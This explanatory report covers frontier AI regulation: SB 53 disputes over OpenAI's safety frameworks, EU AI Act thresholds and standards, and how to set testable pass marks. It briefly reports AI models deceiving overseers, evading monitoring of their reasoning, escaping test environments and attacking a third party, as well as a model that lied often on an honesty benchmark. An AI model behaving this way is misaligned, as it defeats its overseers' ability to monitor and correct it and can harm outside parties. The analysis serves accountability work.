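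The act gives the state no routine way to find out whether a developer has followed its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act does protect employees who work on risk and report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

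### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace the ban with duties modelled on SB 53, which they did in 2026. Compliance now depends on whether a developer follows its own safety framework rather than on how much risk its model poses.

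The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but the act has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a Washington think tank. Of the three states' laws, only California's has produced well-documented disputes about whether a developer followed its framework. There are two, and both concern OpenAI.

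### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken SB 53, because the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and OpenAI did not appear to have them. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it.

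The dispute was about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the safeguards column, OpenAI listed protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" with no further condition. In the risks column, it said that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine OpenAI's other safety work "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

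OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed that this model lacked the autonomy. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

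The safeguards column supports Calvin, but there is also some support for OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that are High in any category, but it lists this requirement as a response to long-range autonomy. Long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's post on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but added "probably". Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule, and no court has decided whether one applies to a safety framework.

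OpenAI's reading also depended on the model's long-range autonomy, for which the company acknowledged it had no robust evaluation or threshold. It had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and its internal experts agreed that the model fell short. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also contains some evidence that supports the critics. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model find novel results after tens of hours of work on hard cyber tasks.

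OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had seen no evidence of autonomy. Its framework set no default for uncertain cases of autonomy, so OpenAI could choose the answer that required less work.

The parties disagreed less about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the clause applied, OpenAI had probably broken it.

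The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

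OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument with a clause like the following, in which the figures are only illustrative:

> This rule applies to any model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity. Before more than 50 employees use the model, the Safety Advisory Group must approve a report showing that monitoring blocked at least 99 of 100 staged sabotage attempts before they took effect. OpenAI may omit the report only if the same version of the model, working without human help, completed fewer than 10 of the 100 tasks in Annex A, each of which takes a skilled person at least eight hours. If OpenAI has not run the Annex A test, it must produce the report.

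The new clause defines large-scale use and specifies how autonomy affects the duty and what happens when nobody has measured it. The Annex A test is still a proxy, and critics could fairly say that ten tasks is too many. But two assessors with access to the company's records would agree on whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI had no such test for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would have needed the report.

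### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute arose because OpenAI now has two overlapping frameworks. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework but also kept its Preparedness Framework. It designated the new document as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. The new document covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets out three risk tiers for every category except manipulation.

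In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework.

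OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer governance framework explains how its practices align with specific regulations. On this view, the newer framework does not add a second set of tests.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives this reply some support. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it called most of the tiers for loss of control "exploratory". But it also wrote, without qualification, that it reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI reviewed them, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. Otherwise, it seems to have broken its framework.

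The omission matters less for cyber offence and weapons, where the tiers closely follow the levels in the Preparedness Framework. Readers can infer that Astra belongs in the top cyber tier because OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. They cannot infer a tier for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. The public had good reason to want a loss-of-control rating. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial tests, and it mentions this ability in its description of the second tier for loss of control.

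Even a successful case might cost OpenAI little. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations in a case like this. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases in each of the three categories with defined tiers, the maximum penalty for the nine violations would be $9 million, for a company valued at $730 billion earlier in the year.

The Attorney General's November suit over the Hugging Face attack makes no claim under SB 53.

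### Whether the law rewards vague writing

Deception law already discourages precise promises, and SB 53 may do the same, because it enforces whatever a company writes. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires, at minimum, adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

OpenAI's two documents fit this prediction. In the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote before SB 53 became law, OpenAI listed safeguards for each level of capability. Its commitment to outside testing was already weak, since it said it would work with outside evaluators if it decided that a model needed deeper testing and evaluators were available. OpenAI made weaker commitments in the document it wrote to satisfy the law, where it promised "appropriate" safety measures and said that it "may" seek outside input.

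Anthropic also separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the compliance document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This is a critic's account, since Gallagher presents the Midas Project's own findings.

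A company might avoid precise commitments because they make it easier for critics to show a breach. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Critics could make their case simply by comparing the score with the limit. Google made a vaguer promise to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When it released an update that more than doubled an earlier Gemini model's score on a reasoning benchmark, it could reply that its existing evaluations still applied.

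Companies wrote vague frameworks before any law made them binding. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued that even OpenAI's relatively detailed policy did not commit the company to specific safeguards. Stelling and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one when they make such changes.

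Competition also explains some of the retreat. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. The pressure he described came from the harm a pause would do to the company, and it would exist without SB 53.

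But competition doesn't explain why a company would leave its detailed policy out of the document that the state can enforce. OpenAI has offered an innocent reason: its voluntary policy defines risks differently and goes beyond what the law requires. That is plausible, and a single document for California and the EU is convenient. But the state may still be unable to enforce OpenAI's most specific commitments. SB 53's clearest effect so far may be to change where companies put their detailed promises, rather than how many they make.

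Supporters of the law accept loose frameworks in exchange for flexibility. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that technologists should take the lead on standards and that the law is arguably better for not being prescriptive. Transparency has already made some scrutiny possible, since the Midas Project could make its accusations only because OpenAI had published both its promises and its system cards.

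The Attorney General may also have a way, so far unused, to penalize developers whose frameworks state only general intentions. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the penalty section covers failure to publish a compliant document. He could argue that a statement of general intentions contains no protocols. A court might disagree, since the act also lets developers merely describe their approach.

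### Proposals to change the law

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

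This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which the present law did not cover. It would still exclude an agent that escaped its test environment but stayed within OpenAI's own systems. The proposal would not have resolved either dispute with the Midas Project, because both concerned what OpenAI had promised in its frameworks. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, went further and called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release.

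The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, addressed the frameworks more directly in November. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they list how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. They also want the state to get better at evaluating models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 does not appear to give any agency a general power to demand more detail, so setting a firm minimum level of detail would probably require an amendment.

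Gallagher argues that better verification would not be enough. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the document requires so little. Gallagher would no longer let the companies write the standards, and points to American accounting, where an independent board supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission writes the rules. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies develop the methods to achieve them. No such body exists for AI, and creating one would take time.

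Legislators could pass a smaller amendment sooner, requiring each framework to name the test for every threshold, the result that triggers each safeguard and what the developer will do when a result is uncertain. Developers would still choose the figures, which addresses part of Ball's objection. Some would choose lenient ones, but outsiders could criticise a specific figure and check whether the developer had kept to it.

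## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

A law can require a company to name its tests, but someone still has to write them. The method is much the same whether the tests are required by law, required by a customer's contract or adopted voluntarily. The writer takes a general promise, picks one harm that would break it, and narrows the wording until a test result could show that the promise had been broken.

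### From a promise to a checklist

Suppose a provider sells a chatbot that energy companies use to answer questions about bills, and promises that it is "safe for people in distress". Some customers who write about a disconnection notice will also say that they can't go on. The provider can turn this promise into a testable requirement in nine steps.

| Step | What the provider writes down | For the chatbot |
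|---|---|---|
| Principle | The promise as published | "Safe for people in distress" |
| Harm | One injury that the promise should prevent | A customer discloses thoughts of suicide, gets no help and later hurts themselves |
| Claim | What the system does to prevent it | The chatbot recognises the disclosure and directs the customer to help |
| Requirement | The claim as a duty, with its scope | In English text chats, the next reply must give a crisis line for the customer's country, offer a human agent and not ask for payment |
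| Indicator | Something to count | The share of disclosures after which the reply breaks the requirement |
| Test | How to produce the count | Simulated conversations, written by clinicians and hidden from the developers |
| Acceptance criterion | The result that allows release, fixed before testing | A share no higher than the pass mark |
| Evidence | What must be on file | The version number, the transcripts and the graders' marks |
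| Owner | Who answers for the result | The head of customer safety, who can refuse the release |

Choosing a specific harm is the main step in narrowing a principle to a testable requirement. "Distress" could mean grief, a panic attack or fear of a violent partner, and a chatbot can also do harm by describing a method of suicide. Each of these needs its own requirement. The provider should draw up the list of harms with people who have worked on crisis lines, because harms missing from the list won't be tested for.

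The claim concerns the chatbot's behaviour because the provider cannot measure before release how many customers will hurt themselves. But a reply could meet the requirement and still not help, so the provider should record why it expects the behaviour to prevent the harm, for example by citing clinical advice. After release, it can check how many customers accepted the offer of a human agent.

The test conversations have to resemble real ones. Few customers will write "I am suicidal" in their first message, so the test set needs hints, misspellings and disclosures that come after twenty messages about meter readings. If the developers see the conversations, they can tune the chatbot to them, and a good score will be weak evidence of how it treats new customers. The chatbot could also pass by giving a crisis number in every reply, even to someone who says "this is killing me" about a long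 wait. A second requirement that limits false alarms would prevent this.

A sentence can contain the word "must" and still be too vague to test. Two assessors could easily disagree about what is appropriate under the requirement "The chatbot must respond appropriately to distressed customers". A simple check is to have two people separately mark the same twenty transcripts against the draft. If their marks often differ, the writer should fix the wording before anyone debates the pass mark.

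The finished entry might read:

> **Suicide disclosures, English text chat.** Before each release, the provider runs the release version on the sealed set of test conversations. A conversation fails if the chatbot's first reply after the disclosure omits a working crisis line for the customer's country, omits the offer of a human agent, or asks for payment. Two trained graders from outside the development team mark every conversation separately, and a clinician settles any disagreement. The chatbot passes if the failure rate is no higher than X%, at the confidence level stated in the test plan. The head of customer safety sets X before testing and signs the result. A missing result counts as a failure.

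The value of X depends on how serious the harm is and how many conversations the provider can test.

Passing the test shows that a chatbot usually offers help when a customer discloses suicidal thoughts in English text, which is not enough to show that it is "safe for people in distress". The provider should either advertise the narrower claim or write and test the remaining requirements.

### Microsoft's goals and requirements

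Microsoft (2022) applied a similar method to all its AI products in its *Responsible AI Standard, v2*. It divided six principles into 17 goals and most of the goals into numbered requirements. Under the first reliability and safety goal, for example, a product team must write down what safe behaviour means for its system, what error rates are acceptable and under what conditions it should work. The team then writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and records the results before release. Microsoft calls the limits "Responsible Release Criteria" and uses them as acceptance criteria.

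The standard sets no maximum error rate, so each team chooses its own. A team that tolerates 30% failures can complete the same paperwork as one that tolerates 1%, unless a reviewer objects.

At Microsoft, a missed criterion doesn't necessarily stop a release. If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, the team and its reviewers write a plan for managing the gap until they can close it. If it misses its safety criteria, the team must reassess the system's intended uses and update the documentation. For some sensitive uses, the company's central Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed, and the team must document any changes to the criteria. Changing a limit after a test can be justified if the test was faulty, but not if the result was merely disappointing.

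Microsoft was also stricter where it had better methods. Teams must set a target for the largest acceptable gap in service between demographic groups. They must also evaluate the system for stereotyping and demeaning outputs and try to improve it, but they don't have to set a limit for these harms. Microsoft noted that techniques for reducing them were less advanced.

One requirement covers claims that go beyond the evidence. If the evidence does not support an intended use, the team must either remove that use from its customer materials and tell current customers, act to close the gap, or discontinue the system. Under this rule, the provider could not keep advertising the chatbot as safe for everyone in distress based on one test in English.

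Microsoft has since rebuilt the standard. According to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the new version separates developers' duties from deployers' and adds safeguards for riskier uses. A central process also verifies before release that teams have dealt with the risks. This check could prevent lenient limits if reviewers can reject a team's figure, rather than only confirm that the team chose one.

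### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The AI Ethics Impact Group, a group of German researchers led by the engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation, proposed a method for outsiders as well as developers. The group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) breaks each value down into criteria, indicators and observables. For transparency, one criterion is that the developer discloses where its data came from. An indicator is whether the developer has documented the data's origin. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from comprehensive logging of all training and operating data down to no logging.

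The answers feed into a label like a refrigerator's energy label. It would rate a system from A to G on each of six values, as the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS explains. The label has no pass mark because the group left regulators and users to decide what is acceptable. A regulator could set one by requiring a minimum rating for risky uses. The group sorted uses into five classes by how severe the harm could be and how much people depend on the decision. It would allow no automated decision systems in the highest class.

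Some of the observables would fail the two-assessor check. For example, the best answer to whether outsiders can find a model's weaknesses is that they can "easily" inspect and test it, but experts could disagree about what is easy. The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledged that its examples were not detailed enough to use directly.

Its more lasting contribution is the argument that nobody can deduce a criterion from a value, or an indicator from a criterion, so people have to make a new value judgement at each level. In the group's example, everyone agrees that a lake's water should be of good quality, but residents want to drink it and fishers want it to feed fish. A low phosphate level is better for drinking than for feeding fish. Chemists can measure the phosphate precisely, but they can't determine from the measurement which use should take priority. The chatbot's provider made a similar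 judgement when it wrote its first requirement about suicide rather than, say, about customers whose partners control their money.

### What frameworks and certificates prove

The group also warned that judging only a company's processes may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. This matters because the two best-known general frameworks for managing AI risk are mainly about process.

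NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups recommended activities under four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it sets its own risk tolerance, measures its system's risks and decides whether to deploy. NIST doesn't issue certificates, so a company that says it follows the framework is relying on its own description of its work. Good records can show that the company considered the right questions, but not that its answers were good enough for release.

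ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is stricter about proof. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its AI work. An independent body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the management system, within a stated scope, met the standard at the time of the audit.

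A management system certificate does not show that any product passed a test. Suppose a chatbot fails its suicide test, and the provider records the failure, follows its written procedure for exceptions and releases the chatbot anyway. An auditor could still find every document in order. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for certification bodies, a certified company therefore may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms.

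Process certificates still have some value, because a provider with poor version control may not know which version of the chatbot it tested, and that would make even a good result useless. But an energy company that wants to know whether the chatbot passed should ask for the test report on the version it is buying.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates both processes and products. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is for a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment, exam marking or some biometric uses. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment.

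Most customer-service chatbots belong to neither group. The energy chatbot could become high-risk if the provider added a telephone version that infers distress from the caller's voice, because this would probably count as emotion recognition, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Inferring distress from text would not count, because the Act's definition covers only inferences from biometric data. Both versions must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, that duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

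Article 9(8) of the AI Act comes close to requiring an acceptance criterion. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A metric is what the provider measures, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit expressed as a rate or a probability. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool might decide in January that the tool can wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants. If tests in March show a rate of 8%, the provider can't defend the release by saying that 8% seems good enough.

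The Act sets no figures for the thresholds. They must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the provider picks the number and an authority may challenge it. Article 9(5) is looser still. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides, so in practice the provider decides first. The Act does make later changes easier to detect, because the technical documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

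For most listed uses, the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment required before sale. The main exception is biometrics, including emotion recognition. There the provider must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved, unless it has fully applied recognised standards or specifications. AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing procedure, such as the one for medical devices. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

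White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses were due to start. The regulation postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before these dates come under the new duties only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore release a recruitment tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never test it against a threshold under Article 9(8). The exemption may matter less than it appears to, because few software companies leave a product unchanged for long.

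### The missing European standards

Words such as "appropriate" leave providers unsure what will satisfy an authority. The EU's usual remedy is a **harmonised standard**, a detailed technical document that the European Commission requests from standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the content of each standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law.

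Once the reference to a standard is published, a provider that follows the standard has a **presumption of conformity**, which an authority can rebut. The provider may use another method, but must then demonstrate compliance itself. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping does not show that a system meets the accuracy requirement.

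By early December 2026 the AI Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for design, testing, data management and similar work. It therefore has the same limitation as ISO/IEC 42001, because a company can have an excellent quality management system and still have a recruitment tool that rejects too many qualified people.

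The legal effect of EN 18286 is not entirely clear. The sentence in the Act that grants the presumption of conformity mentions the requirements for high-risk systems themselves and the duties for general-purpose models, but not the provider's duty to have a quality management system. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for that duty elsewhere in the same article, which suggests that legislators meant to include it.

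The standards that apply most directly to the product are unfinished. *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft on risk management for comment in May 2026. They sent out a draft on cybersecurity the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also listed the first part of a standard on trustworthiness as still under development.

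These drafts are well behind schedule. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then made a new request with a deadline of August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on the draft went well. Experts would then address the consultation comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A provider could therefore gain a legal presumption of conformity by following a standard with known flaws.

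The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for release decisions because private standards bodies will largely determine what counts as "appropriate" testing.

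If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write **common specifications** itself, and these create the same presumption. A provider that departs from them must justify why its own solution is at least equivalent. If neither standards nor common specifications exist by December 2027, the provider of the voice chatbot would have to use a notified body.

Standards are unlikely to set many pass thresholds themselves. The same risk management standard has to cover AI systems that mark exams and systems that control gas networks, and no single error rate could suit both. Standards can more realistically tell providers how to choose a threshold, how to test against it and what to record.

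### Precise rules and open-ended duties

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. (Confusingly, a technical standard like EN 18286 is usually closer to a set of rules.) In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues examine the choice between the two for frontier AI, and call open-ended standards "principles".

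Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier for regulators to enforce. But they can become outdated quickly, and companies may comply with them without reducing the risk. Open-ended principles adapt better to new technology and suit cases where the regulator doesn't know what conduct would be safest. However, they are more expensive to enforce, because someone has to work out what each one requires in each case.

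Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a spectrum from broad principles to specific rules. For each safety practice, they ask how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. They recommend that governments start with broad principles, supervise companies closely and quickly build expertise, then add more specific rules over time. This advice assumes that frontier risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are still new and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also depends on close supervision. California's SB 53 adopted the flexible part but gave the state no routine way to check compliance, and the disputes over OpenAI's frameworks followed.

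In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing when many similar cases arise. Suicide disclosures to a chatbot fit this description, since they may occur thousands of times a year and clinicians have a reasonable idea of what a good reply contains. A rule is harder to write for a new ability in a frontier model, because perhaps nobody yet knows which test would reveal it. A rule written too early could force developers to run a useless test and let them claim credit for passing.

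Providers and regulators can combine specific requirements with open-ended ones. Article 9(8), for example, requires an appropriate numerical threshold but leaves open what counts as appropriate. The chatbot's provider could add a general entry to its checklist saying that the head of customer safety must refuse release if anyone has reported a serious danger that the tests don't cover and the provider hasn't resolved. This entry is less objective than the others because two assessors might disagree about what is "serious". But without it, the provider could release a chatbot that passed every test even though a tester had seen it urge a customer to hide suicidal thoughts from their family.

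### Choices that no metric settles

A deeper objection is that better measurement cannot resolve the moral disagreements in some principles, of which fairness is the standard example.

Suppose a bank uses a tool to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 500 of 1,000 applicants would default, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 would. The tool seems to treat the groups equally because, in each group, it flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

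| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Share of reliable applicants wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The bank can't adjust the tool to make all three measures equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that no imperfect tool can do this when groups default at different rates, so the bank has to decide which inequality to accept.

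For AI systems that allocate loans, jobs and similar opportunities, Microsoft's own standard requires teams to set a target for the largest difference between the rates at which groups receive them. If a bank using such a system approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, the difference is 30 percentage points. Microsoft chose the measure, but each team sets the limit and may record "justifiable factors" for any difference that remains. Microsoft conceded that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs" and told teams to consult a lawyer.

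Critics can fairly object that a fairness metric may hide a moral choice behind a number. The best reply is for the provider to state the choice and have someone sign it. The bank's chief risk officer could write that the bank will keep the gap in wrongful flags below three percentage points, expects to lose more money on bad loans as a result, and considered and rejected equal approval rates. The requirement would then be objective in the limited sense used here, because two assessors could agree on whether the bank met it even if one of them thought the bank had chosen the wrong kind of fairness.

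Signing the statement does not make the choice right or lawful. Discrimination law may already forbid some of the options, and the applicants affected by the errors had no part in the decision. If the bank keeps the statement internal, they won't know it exists. Publishing it would at least let them, or a regulator acting for them, challenge the choice itself instead of arguing about whether the tool is "fair".

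## Setting the pass mark and the size of the test

The chatbot provider still has to choose a number for X in its requirement that the failure rate on suicide disclosures be "no higher than X%". To do this, it has to decide how much harm it will accept and convert that into a maximum failure rate. That maximum, stated with the confidence required, is the **pass mark**. The provider then needs enough tests to show that the chatbot meets it. Providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act will have to do the same, because Article 9(8) requires a threshold without supplying a figure.

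### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

Suppose the energy companies expect four million chats a year, and customers disclose suicidal thoughts in 2,000 of them. Clinicians estimate that, at worst, one failed reply in 50 would lead to a serious injury that a correct reply would have prevented. The head of customer safety decides to accept an average of one such injury in 25 years, or 0.04 a year. The tolerable failure rate is the tolerable number of injuries divided by the number that would occur if every reply failed:

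0.04 ÷ (2,000 × 1/50) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

At this rate the chatbot would mishandle about two disclosures a year.

The pass mark depends on how many people use the product. If the provider sells the chatbot to ten times as many customers and still accepts only one injury in 25 years, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. The pass mark also depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. A limit of 1 in 20 might be reasonable for wrong answers about office opening hours.

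The rate should count only replies to disclosures. If the provider promised that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all chats would go wrong in this way, it could keep that promise even if the chatbot mishandled all 2,000 disclosures, since 2,000 in four million is 1 in 2,000.

The clinicians' estimate of 1 in 50 is the weakest figure here, so the provider should choose a pessimistic value and record the reasons. It should name an acceptable number of injuries even though some people will object, because releasing the chatbot without one still means accepting some injuries, without knowing how many. The provider should also find out how often human agents mishandle disclosures. If they fail 1 time in 20, holding back a chatbot that fails 1 time in 500 could leave customers worse off.

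### How many tests the provider needs

If the chatbot fails a share *p* of disclosures, and the test conversations are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The provider wants a chatbot that fails 1 time in 1,000 to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The provider therefore needs 2,995 conversations with no failure. A quick approximation is to divide three by the limit, which gives 3,000.

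To allow one failure, the provider adds the chance of exactly one, which could occur in any of the *n* conversations:

0.999^*n* + *n* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 4,742.

Statisticians would say that either test shows "with 95% confidence" that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a chatbot that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because if a provider tested only bad chatbots, every one that passed would be bad.

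Public test sets are too small for this limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Passing every prompt shows only that the rate of harmful responses is below about 1 in 174. That is still useful for ruling out common failures, and Kaur, who works at a security company, argues against dismissing such tests.

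For very rare harms, the number of tests needed becomes impractical. Showing that the failure rate is below a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 tests without a failure, which is one reason developers of frontier models rely on capability tiers for catastrophic risks.

### Releasing a bad system or holding back a good one

A provider can err by releasing a system that is worse than the limit or by holding back one that is better. The 2,995-conversation test protects well against the first error but badly against the second. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, its chance of passing is 0.9995^2,995, or about 22%, so the provider would wrongly hold it back nearly four times out of five.

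The table gives the chance of passing three tests that are equally strict at the limit.

| True failure rate | 2,995 conversations, no failures allowed | 4,742 conversations, one allowed | 19,450 conversations, 12 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% | Almost 100% |

A provider with a small budget can run the shortest test if it builds a chatbot far better than the limit requires. Otherwise it has to pay for a longer test or accept many needless delays.

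How strict the test should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who at first finds failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely. This regulator would need 9,204 tests without a failure before approving the release. But even a system with the lower failure rate would get through that many tests without a failure only 1% of the time. The regulator would do better to require a larger test and allow some failures.

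### Related test conversations

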